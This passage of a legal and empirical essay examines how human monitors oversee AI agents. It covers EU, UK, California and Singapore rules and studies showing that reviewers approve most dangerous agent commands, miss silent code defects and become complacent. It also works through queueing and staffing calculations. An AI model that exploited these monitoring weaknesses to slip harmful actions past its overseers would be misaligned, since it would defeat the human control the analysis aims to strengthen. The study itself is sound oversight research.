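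The Act's treatment of automation bias has the same weakness. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that developers only have to enable monitors to be *aware* of the bias. The provision doesn't require anyone to show that the bias has fallen, and an on-screen warning might be enough. The duty also falls only on the developer, although the deployer controls some causes of the bias, such as how work is organised. A breach would also be hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased monitor should have concluded. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias.

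Until those standards exist, companies must rely on non-binding advice. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), published a guide to Article 14 that suggests a "forced error" mode, which inserts wrong outputs to test whether the system's overseers notice. The guide restricts this mode to test environments because a planted error in live use might cause a real one.

The guide's advice on volume is less useful. It accepts that there are often too many actions for a person to intervene in every one, but says that high-risk uses usually call for a person to validate each action, even at high volume. Suppose the company in the running example used its agents for hiring and followed this advice. Its six monitors have a combined 30 hours a day for 40,000 actions, or 2.7 seconds per action. I doubt that any court would call that oversight, even though a person would have validated every action.

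The developer's instructions could still set a numerical limit on each monitor's workload. Article 14 lets a developer specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions. If the instructions limited each monitor to 80 flagged actions a day, a deployer that sent each one 300 would be breaking a specific rule. Developers have mixed incentives to set such a limit, since it would protect them after an accident but make their product more expensive to run.

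### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The recitals of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

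The same recitals describe a grace period. If a type of system is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, companies can keep supplying it without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. Developers update agents often, so how long an agent stays exempt may depend on whether replacing its underlying model counts as a significant change.

One staffing duty already applies to deployers generally, including those whose systems are not high-risk. Deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but the Omnibus weakened this to a duty to take measures to support its development. The weaker duty would give little help to a claimant suing today over an action that an overseer missed.

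### Product liability and the missing directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm from AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts presume causation in some conditions and order AI providers to hand over evidence. The Commission concluded that governments were unlikely to agree on the proposal and withdrew it, as recorded in its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

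The new Product Liability Directive did survive. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it covers products placed on the market after 8 December. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and its definition of a product includes software. The text, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires a court to presume that a product was defective if any of these is true:

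- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has required
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use

If a claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can get a presumption by showing that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

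When Article 14 takes effect, a high-risk agent without a working stop function could well fall under the second presumption. Understaffing would not, because Article 26 regulates the deployer's conduct rather than the product. A person who sues the deployer over an exhausted monitor therefore has to rely on ordinary national rules, without the help with proof available to someone who sues the developer over a faulty stop button. However, a deployer that builds an agent for its own use counts as a manufacturer.

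The directive also does not reduce a developer's liability to the victim when a defect and a third party's omission, such as the monitor's, together cause the damage. National law may, however, let the developer recover some of the money from the deployer. If a product's specific purpose is to prevent damage, a court must take its failure to do so into account. This could apply to an automated check sold as protection against harmful actions.

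Many victims of an agent's mistakes would still get nothing under this directive. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of data not used for professional purposes. The hosting firm's corporate client could not claim for its lost database, though a student whose private coursework disappeared with it conceivably could.

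A claimant generally has three years to sue under the directive, counted from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The AI Act, however, requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. A deployer that deletes its logs at six months may erase the record of what the monitor saw before anyone asks for it, which could hurt a careful monitor as much as the claimant.

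### Britain's rule for people in self-driving cars

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A vehicle that can drive safely only while somebody watches the road therefore fails the test, and drivers who trust such a system can still be prosecuted or sued.

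The reason is what the Scottish Law Commission called the "problem of passivity". People find it harder to monitor a task passively than to take part in it, and they respond poorly once their attention has wandered. The law reformers concluded that users of self-driving systems "should not be held accountable for failing to notice problems".

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls the person in the driving seat the user-in-charge. Under the Act's part on criminal liability, that person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives while the self-driving feature is on. This immunity does not cover, for instance, being unfit to drive or deliberately tampering with the equipment to use the feature where it is not authorised. It applies only to criminal offences and penalty charges, not compensation. Parliament left these sections to come into force after the Act passed.

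The immunity normally ends when the vehicle has issued a transition demand, the Act's term for a request to take over, and the time allowed has run out. Ministers must set requirements designed to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that any possible user, including people with disabilities, can perceive the demand and has enough time to prepare and take control. The vehicle must keep driving safely in the meantime and give a second warning when the time is up. If the person still does not take control, the vehicle must deal with that safely. If it fails to, the person keeps their immunity for any resulting offence.

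A flagged action similarly demands somebody's attention, and the same conditions would suit it well. The agent should do nothing dangerous while it waits, and an action that nobody reviews in time should not go ahead, so that an overloaded monitor causes delay instead of damage.

The immunity is harder to copy for AI agents. Britain can excuse the person in the seat because the Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and there is no comparable test for agents that move money or delete files. For journeys with no user-in-charge, the Act lets ministers license an operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. This operator is in a similar position to a deployer, and the duty falls on an organisation that can hire more people.

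### California and Singapore

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make them automatically liable. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault. In the hypothetical hosting case, the firm could not defend itself against its client by arguing that the agent chose to run `terraform destroy` on its own.

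Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends requiring human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly checking that human oversight still works. Failing to follow voluntary guidance is not negligence per se, but a claimant could use the guidance as evidence of precautions that a reasonable deployer would have known about.

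### Demanding vigilance that nobody can supply

If the British reasoning is right and people are bad at passive watching, the European approach relies on an alertness they cannot sustain. It may also make matters worse by reassuring everyone else. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is overseeing it. A European Parliament opinion quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier warned that a human in the loop is not a feasible corrective in all cases, but the final Act's recitals no longer acknowledge the risk of automation bias so explicitly.

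Neither article imposes a duty on the monitor personally. Article 14 requires the developer to build a system that people can effectively oversee, with measures that match its risks and autonomy. If nobody could stay alert while watching a particular agent, the developer has to change the system, perhaps by making it pause before irreversible actions, and the deployer has to assign enough competent people and support them adequately. Telling the monitor to concentrate harder does not satisfy the law. On this reading, evidence that vigilance is impossible counts against the companies and in favour of the monitor.

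The reply is persuasive as an interpretation of the text, but its practical force depends on somebody finding out how well the monitors perform, and the Act gives deployers an incentive not to test them. If a deployer finds that its monitors miss most harmful actions, it may then have "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk, and so have to suspend it. Without tests, it can more easily say that it had no such reason. A standard of care could remove this incentive by treating the failure to test as a breach in itself.

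## How much reviewers catch, and how this falls with time and load

The most direct evidence on how well people catch an agent's dangerous actions comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, then recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused to approve the command.

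The share of dangerous commands that testers refused fell as sessions got longer, from about 17% of those that appeared early in a session to about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

With this many testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. It is less certain that the testers resemble working monitors. A deletion in the test environment would have had no consequences for them, and someone guarding an employer's database might well read more carefully. But the test commands were also easier to recognise than many real ones. An earlier engineering post by Anthropic lists harmful actions by agents inside the company, including deleting branches of shared code after misinterpreting an instruction. A reviewer would have to remember the instruction to catch that mistake.

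The decline from 17% to 5% is less well supported than the overall figure. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two percentages describe different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

Anthropic compared the testers with an automated check that it also sells, and the check blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison found it easy to believe that people who must constantly click "OK" will not keep an agent safe, but he pointed out that the check missed 11%.

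The company's figures imply that testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the check blocked, and 6 of the 116 that it let through. Monitors in the running example see only what their check has flagged, so the first rate, 14.6%, is more relevant to them. At that rate the six of them would stop about 0.4 of the 4 harmful actions that occur each day, an overall catch rate of 11% instead of the 50% assumed earlier. They would probably do better than this, because the testers had no warning from any software that a command was suspicious.

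### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Users often reject a plan because they want something different built, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch. It does suggest that they read at least some of what the agent shows them. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, which users have opinions about, while a permission prompt shows one command from the middle of work they may not have followed.

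Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 115 software practitioners about permission requests. Of those who answered, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but, after many similar requests, "stopped caring". People tend to overstate their own diligence, so practitioners are probably less careful than they reported.

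Careful reading also doesn't help if the prompt omits information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains.

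Some harm does not appear in any single approval prompt. An agent might copy customer records into a shared folder for one task and make that folder public for another, and each step could look reasonable by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that reviewers cannot catch this by approving actions one at a time, and that they can find it in a full log only if they are willing to reconstruct what happened.

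### Failing to see the difference

During the Second World War, radar operators became much less likely to detect a signal as their watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a clock test. People watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps for up to two hours and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more of the jumps as time went on. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, lists conditions that make it worse, including brief, faint or improbable signals.

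The catch rate can fall even when people are no worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. Signal detection theory separates that ability, called sensitivity (d′), from the criterion (β), which is how strong the evidence must be before a person reports a signal. For a monitor, the evidence is the probability that a harmful action would look like the one under review, divided by the probability that a harmless action would. The monitor refuses the action when this ratio exceeds β, so a monitor with a high β may notice something odd and still approve the action.

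Raja Parasuraman, another psychologist, found that sensitivity itself declines mainly when items arrive quickly and the person must compare each one with something held in memory. A programmer clicking through prompts may face both conditions. The monitors in the running example handle about 20 actions an hour, so speed is unlikely to be their main problem. But they have to remember a lot, because nobody can judge `terraform destroy` without knowing what the state file contains. If sensitivity is the problem, the deployer can slow the pace or show the information needed for the comparison on the screen.

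### Approving because harm is rare

People also miss harmful actions they can recognise, because they have come to expect harmless ones. In visual search experiments, for example, people looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage miss a larger share of them when weapons are rare, which is called the rare-target effect.

Signal detection theory explains why such a shift can even be sensible. Gawron gives the formula for the best criterion, which in a monitor's terms is

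β = [P(harmless) ÷ P(harmful)] × [V(right approval) + C(wrong refusal)] ÷ [V(right refusal) + C(wrong approval)]

P is how common each kind of action is, V is the value of a right decision, and C is how bad a wrong one is. On the day described earlier, the automated check flagged 400 harmless actions and 3 harmful ones. If the monitor values all right decisions equally and considers all mistakes equally bad, the best criterion is 400 ÷ 3, or about 133. The monitor should refuse only when the evidence is at least 133 times as typical of a harmful action as of a harmless one.

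Estimating how this affects the catch rate requires a plausible value for sensitivity. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people without software backgrounds approve or refuse 18 actions by a simulated assistant, each described in plain language. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants refused 59.6% of these and about 6% of the actions that the task required. These rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8 in the standard model, which assumes that the evidence for each type of action follows a normal curve of the same width.

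The table shows how monitors with the same sensitivity would perform with a neutral criterion of 1 and with a criterion of 133.

| | Criterion of 1 | Criterion of 133 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 82% | 3% |
| Harmless actions wrongly refused | 18% | 0.01% |

The monitors in both columns can tell harmful actions from harmless ones equally well. Real monitors do not calculate β, but experience may push them in the same direction. Gawron describes a "vicious circle" hypothesis, in which people who seldom report a signal conclude that signals are even rarer than they are, and then report fewer still.

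Problems were rarer in Anthropic's experiment than in Yan's, which may explain part of the gap between their catch rates of 13.6% and 59.6%. Overreach made up 39% of what Yan's participants saw, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine prompts. The experiments also differ in other ways, including session length and the technical knowledge reviewers needed.

The two kinds of mistake do not cost the company the same amount, however. If approving a harmful action costs 133 times as much as refusing a harmless one, and the V terms are negligible, the rarity and the cost cancel out and the best criterion returns to 1. If each wrong refusal causes $20 of delay, this happens when a harmful action costs about $2,700, far less than most companies would pay to recover a lost database. The monitor's own incentives are different, because a colleague complains immediately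 about a wrong refusal, while a wrong approval usually has no visible consequence for weeks.

To correct this, monitors need to know how common harmful actions are and which ones they missed, and they need to be able to refuse an action without being punished for the delay. Telling them to concentrate will not work, but planted test cases can supply some of the feedback they need. Training also matters. Gawron reports that performance declined more among newly trained operators than among experienced ones, and that the new operators declined less if their training had contained few signals. A course that shows new monitors one attack after another may therefore prepare them badly for a week in which nearly everything is harmless.

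### Trusting a reliable machine

Complacency, the habit of checking less because the machine has usually been right, is closely related to automation bias. A complacent monitor may never look at the evidence, so adjusting their criterion will not help.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. When one participant was ordering food, the agent's log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained two. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been with the old display.

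A monitor who reviews flagged actions can trust both the agent and the automated check too much, because the agent has given a plausible reason for its command and the check has passed the action to a person instead of blocking it. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, add that members of a team may each assume that a colleague or the software will catch a failure. Misplaced trust is less likely when the monitor sees evidence that does not come from the agent, such as the cloud provider's list of the servers a command would delete.

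### Whether laboratory findings apply to real work

Classic vigilance experiments use dull, simple displays, whereas people in real monitoring jobs usually have other things to do and take breaks. In a two-hour simulation that was closer to a real job, 131 students each supervised four drones. They counted symbols on aerial images, distinguished enemy tanks from nearly identical friendly ones, and handled several smaller tasks. Software suggested an answer for every image, and its suggestions were right 86.7% of the time for one group and 60% for the other.

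Performance fell, but later than in classic laboratory experiments, where most of the decline comes in the first 20 to 30 minutes. Students with the less reliable software identified tanks fairly steadily for 45 minutes and then got worse for an hour. They recovered in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because they could see the drones approaching the end of their routes. Performance declined less on the easier task, counting symbols.

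The students also relied less on the software's tank suggestions as time passed, even in the group whose software was usually right. The researchers had expected tired people to rely on the suggestions more. Growing trust in the software therefore cannot explain every decline. Personality tests did not predict who performed well, which is discouraging for deployers who hope to solve the problem through hiring.

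Sharpe and Tyndall argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that uninterrupted vigilance is impossible for anyone and that no training can provide it. They write that attention rises and falls several times a second, and that even highly trained lifeguards become significantly less vigilant within 10 minutes. Elite soldiers and experienced meditators can hold their attention for unusually long periods, but closer measurement still shows lapses.

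Their conclusion is convincing, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. The lifeguard comparison fits a person watching an agent live much better than one working through a queue. A lifeguard's short lapse can be disastrous because a swimmer may go under in that time. A flagged action in a queue stays on the screen until somebody decides, so a reviewer whose mind wanders for a few seconds can read the line again.

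Other researchers doubt that the laboratory decrement fully applies to skilled work, because experienced operators can partly compensate with their knowledge of the situation and the procedures. Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge this objection and concede that whether hard limits exist is still an open question. They also cite a review that found performance declining within 5 to 15 minutes in military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding work. From the review's effect sizes, they infer that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance. This inference is too strong because the statistic they use, partial eta squared, excludes variation due to other factors, such as differences between people.

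Sharpe and colleagues note that there is no agreed limit, based on vigilance research, on how long a person should monitor without a break. A claimant therefore cannot point to a standard number of minutes that a deployer exceeded. The evidence on remedies is better. *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, a 2026 dissertation, reviews 52 studies and counts sleep, breaks and changes of task (all forms of preparatory care) among the most sustainable ways to maintain vigilance.

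### Confident reviewers who missed the fault

People who review finished work can take their time, but they often do not read all of it. Interviews with 17 developers, summarised in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), describe oversight that relies on spot-checks and rules of thumb.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how well such review works. They gave each of 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the supplied tests. In two others, a fault made the tests fail visibly. The instructions warned that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

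Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects that had results (39%). When they failed, they still rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Yan found a similar mismatch in one group that set standing rules for the assistant in advance. That group approved two thirds of the overreach the assistant asked them about, yet reported feeling highly in control.

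In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did some checking beyond the required tests, but often their checks could not have revealed the defect. One program, meant to reconcile a customer's charges, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero.

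In 40 cases participants checked a risk that the task's requirements raised, and they fixed the defect in 26 of them (65%). In the 31 cases without such a check, they fixed 2. This matters for causation because a claimant has to show that proper care would probably have prevented the loss. The 65% rate would support that claim, but the overall rate of 39% would not. Part of the difference is probably due to skill, though, since the six beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%.

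The type of defect made an even larger difference. Participants fixed the hardest one 8% of the time and the easiest 75% of the time. A court therefore learns little from an average catch rate, and an expert witness would have to say how hard the action in question was to catch.

Seeing the agent fail seems to have made participants more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This fits the idea that a single success is enough to restore trust, but Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive because those 11 cases involved six people. Feedback appears to have had a more lasting effect. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may account for some of the increase.

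The experiment also bears on whether a deployer's records can prove that a monitor was diligent. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, though the longer figure includes time spent on the repair. They also went without typing for a larger share of the time on successful tasks. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure. A monitor whose log shows a long pause may therefore have been reading carefully, and a burst of clicks does not prove diligence. The monitor's recollection of having felt sure is very weak evidence.

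### Whether using agents erodes the skill to oversee them

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation, in which the person supervising a machine gets less practice as it takes over more of the job, and is least prepared to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to agents and argues that oversight "degrades the overseer". The paper cites research linking heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking and fading professional skill, and warns that people who learn a task with an agent may never learn enough to judge its work.

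The argument is plausible, but nobody has yet followed monitors of agents over months or years to see whether they get worse. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with programmers is only an indirect test. Programmers with stronger Python skills were better at fixing silent defects, while those who had used agents more were neither better nor worse. This suggests that experience of supervising agents is a poor substitute for knowing the underlying work. The experiment doesn't show whether supervising agents had weakened anyone's Python skills, though one person interviewed for the same project said her coding skills were "getting rusty".

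If Mitchell and colleagues are right, a monitor could be competent when hired and fall below the standard of care two years later because of the job itself. The law would still hold the monitor to the standard of a competent person. A claimant could also argue that the deployer should have preserved the monitor's skills, for example by having them regularly do some of the work by hand.

### What a careful monitor can be expected to catch

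| Experiment | Reviewers | What they had to catch | How common it was | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | A clearly dangerous command | One per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with Python skills | Silent defects in code | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Yan | 34 people without software backgrounds | Actions beyond the user's request | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |

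These averages make it unreasonable to assume that a competent person catches nearly everything. They do not define the standard of care, however, because they describe ordinary reviewers, many of whom were not being careful.

It is reasonable to expect monitors to catch a danger that is visible on the screen, such as the command that ended with the symbol for a user's entire home directory, when they know the field, have minutes to decide, and have not just approved dozens of similar actions. It is also reasonable to expect them to carry out a defined step, such as listing what a command will delete, because this does not depend on noticing that something is wrong. They should also be able to say which risk they checked, since rerunning the supplied tests would have revealed none of the silent defects in the Python experiment.

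It is much less reasonable to expect a monitor to detect harm that the prompt does not show, unless the procedure tells them to look elsewhere. Even a full log does not always help. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred, so a patient reader would have had something to find, but not necessarily in the other 28%. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions, so the proportion could be quite different for payments or deletions.

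Records of real use do not show how much reviewers catch either. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of programmers' sessions with coding agents, code written almost entirely by agents introduced security flaws at about 3.8 times the rate of code written only by people. That ratio depends on both how many flaws the agents wrote and how many the programmers missed.

None of the experiments tested people who monitor agents full time, know that software has flagged every action they see, and have three minutes for each. They might do much better than the testers because they know the systems and could lose their jobs over a miss. They might also do worse, because they see thousands of harmless actions and the effect of rarity can build up over months. At a catch rate of 14.6%, a monitor in the running example would miss 113 harmful actions a year, compared with 53 at the 60% assumed earlier.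 Only measurement in the actual job can show which rate is closer to what careful people achieve.

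## How many flagged actions one monitor can review

How much a monitor catches depends partly on how long they can spend on each action, and the deployer largely decides that when it sets the review load. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the basic constraint for institutions that rely on people to check AI output. If V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L the time one item needs for a proper review, and C the reviewing time available, the institution can review everything properly only if

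V × L ≤ C

In the running example, each monitor reviews for five hours (300 minutes) a day. At three minutes per action, one monitor can review at most 100 actions a day, and six can review 600. Keeping 30% of the time free lowers these limits to 70 and 420. The automated check flags an average of 420 actions a day.

Suppose a change to the check raised that number to 1,000. Proper review would take 3,000 minutes, and the six monitors have 1,800. They could leave 400 actions unreviewed or spend 1.8 minutes on each instead of three, but they could not review all 1,000 properly however hard they tried. A claimant could prove this from the deployer's count of flagged actions and working hours, without evidence of what a monitor was thinking.

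The deployer may not notice the overload. Naito points out that an institution responds only to the errors its reviewers detect. If the monitors' catch rate on 3.6 harmful flagged actions a day fell from 60% to 40%, they would stop 1.4 a day instead of 2.2. A manager who counted only refusals might then conclude that the agents were behaving better.

### Measuring the minutes

Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and for most kinds of review nobody has measured L. Hospitals offer an example of how to measure it. *Implantable cardiac monitors* describes nine people at five sites who reviewed 1,972 heart recordings sent by patients' implants. They averaged 34 seconds per recording, or 105 recordings an hour. The researchers expected 40 recordings a day from every 100 patients, which they estimated would take 23 minutes of staff time. But the rate ranged from 27 an hour at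 one hospital to 150 at another, and at the slowest hospital the same 40 recordings would take about an hour and a half.

A deployer can time its monitors in the same way, separately for each type of action. Suppose the company's 420 flagged actions break down like this:

| Type of action | Flagged per day | Minutes per review | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine commands | 240 | 1 | 240 |
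| Payments | 130 | 4 | 520 |
| Deletions | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| All | 420 | 3 (average) | 1,260 |

If deletions doubled to 100 and routine commands fell to 190, the monitors would still receive 420 actions, but review time would rise to 1,710 minutes, or 95% of the time they have. A cap on the number of actions would not prevent this increase, so the deployer needs a cap in minutes or a separate cap for each type of action.

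Timing monitors at their usual pace may only measure how much they already rush. It is better to give competent people ample time, include some harmful actions, and time the reviews that reach the right answer. Correct reviews may well take longer than failed ones, as they did in the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

The measurement should also cover every part of a review, which Naito divides into triage (working out what kind of item it is), judgment and response. The response is easy to leave out because approving an action takes one click, but a monitor who refuses one may spend a quarter of an hour explaining the decision to a colleague whose work has stopped.

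### Why some time must stay free

Flagged actions do not arrive at even intervals, so monitors who have just enough time on average will often have too little. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, applies a standard model of queues to this problem. Actions arrive at random at a rate of λ an hour, and each of c monitors can complete μ reviews an hour. The average wait before a review begins is

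W = P(wait) ÷ (cμ − λ)

where P(wait) is the chance that every monitor is busy when an action arrives. The bottom of the fraction is the monitors' spare capacity, so the wait grows very quickly as that approaches zero. The table applies the formula to the six monitors, assuming that they work the same five hours and share one queue.

| Flagged per day | Reviewing time in use | Average wait | Share waiting over ten minutes |
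|---|---|---|---|
| 420 | 70% | 34 seconds | 0.1% |
| 480 | 80% | 1.3 minutes | 1% |
| 540 | 90% | 3.7 minutes | 10% |
| 570 | 95% | 8.7 minutes | 32% |

Going from 540 actions a day to 570 adds less than 6% to the work but more than doubles the wait. Sharing a queue also shortens the wait, which at 420 actions a day averages 34 seconds but would average seven minutes if each monitor had a separate list.

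Monitors also need free time to clear a backlog. Suppose an agent gets stuck in a loop and produces 60 extra flagged actions. At 420 a day, the monitors can finish 36 more actions an hour than arrive, so they catch up in an hour and 40 minutes. At 570 a day, they can finish only six more an hour than arrive, so catching up takes ten hours, or two working days. A staffing method for plant control rooms, published by Britain's safety regulator (HSE, 2001), similarly requires the assessor to consider the worst cases for both consequences and workload, not an ordinary shift.

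A long queue also discourages careful review. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that checks AI-generated drafts. In the model, AI can reduce the average human time per task while making everyone wait longer, because the occasional failure requires long rework. Reviewing one draft also delays everything behind it, so a careful review causes more total delay when the team is busier. If a monitor spends ten minutes on a deletion while 30 other actions wait, colleagues will probably complain.

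The deployer should not count gaps in the queue as rest, because they come at random and a monitor cannot plan around them. If the five hours of reviewing include breaks, the deployer should subtract those before calculating anything else. The 30% is an assumption, and a company whose agents can safely wait an hour could manage with less.

### Whether to hire a seventh monitor

The Hand formula applies to staffing as it does to any other precaution. A seventh monitor would reduce the load from 70 actions each to 60. Suppose this costs $400 a day and raises the monitors' catch rate from 60% to 62%. On 3.6 harmful flagged actions a day, they would stop another 0.072, or roughly one more every two weeks. The hire is worth its cost if

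$400 < 0.072 × average loss

which is true when the average loss exceeds about $5,600. If the typical harmful action destroys a database worth $50,000, the seventh monitor prevents $3,600 of expected loss a day, and a company that refuses to pay $400 for that is negligent under the formula. If the typical harm is a $500 payment to the wrong supplier, the saving is $36 a day and six monitors are enough.

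The result depends on the assumed two-point improvement. The break-even loss would rise to $22,000 if the improvement were half a point and fall to $2,200 if it were five points. Each further hire needs its own calculation because the benefit will probably shrink. If an eighth monitor added one point, the break-even loss would be about $11,000.

The company should also consider cheaper ways to get the same improvement. If showing monitors a list of what each deletion would remove cost $50 a day and also added two points, the company should do that first, and then hire a seventh monitor only if doing so would add enough further improvement. A deployer that has never compared catch rates at different loads cannot make these calculations and will struggle to persuade a court that it considered the question.

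### Occupations that already limit the load

#### Slides

The closest equivalent to a cap on monitors' workload is the US federal limit for technicians who screen cervical smears, who also look for rare abnormalities among mostly normal items. A technician may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than eight hours, which averages 4.8 minutes per slide at the maximum (42 CFR 493.1274, eCFR). The limit applies to a technician's total across all laboratories, and laboratories may not use it as a performance target.

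Each technician also has a personal limit, which a supervisor sets based partly on a second review of 10% of the cases the technician called negative. The supervisor reassesses the limit at least every six months.

The number is open to dispute. New York's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), has proposed a limit of 80 for gynecologic slides. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that when regulators approved software to assist the screening in 2003, they allowed 200 slides a day with one device, and later 170 with another. A separate CAP Today article argues that technicians should average no more than 70 a day, counting a slide as half if they look only at the fields of view the device selects. Deployers should be wary of raising a monitor's limit because an automated check narrows the search, since the check does not make each remaining decision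 quicker.

The procedure transfers very well to monitoring AI agents, particularly the personal limit based on measured performance. The figure of 100 does not transfer, because everything a technician needs is on the slide, while a monitor may have to look in another system to find out what a command will do.

#### Baggage

Airport screeners have a limit on how long they work without a break, rather than on their daily total. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) normally limits people who screen cabin bags by X-ray to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by a break of at least ten minutes. In an experiment by the research centre CASRA (2018), screeners had 12 seconds to judge each image. At that pace, a screener would judge 100 bags in 20 minutes, which is as many decisions as a monitor in the running example could make in a day.

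The 20-minute limit fits the laboratory findings on when vigilance falls. It applies best to someone who watches an agent live or works through a rapid stream of prompts. The equivalent rule for hold baggage applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow, and a monitor who gets one action every four minutes has gaps between them. Applying the ratio anyway would leave 200 of the 300 minutes for reviewing, enough for 66 actions.

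#### Alarms

Two industry guidelines for plant control rooms, EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2, set targets for how often alarms should demand an operator's attention. As summarised in IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), the target is about one alarm every ten minutes. More than two in that time is poor, and more than ten is a "flood" that the operator cannot manage. The stated reason for the target is that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover.

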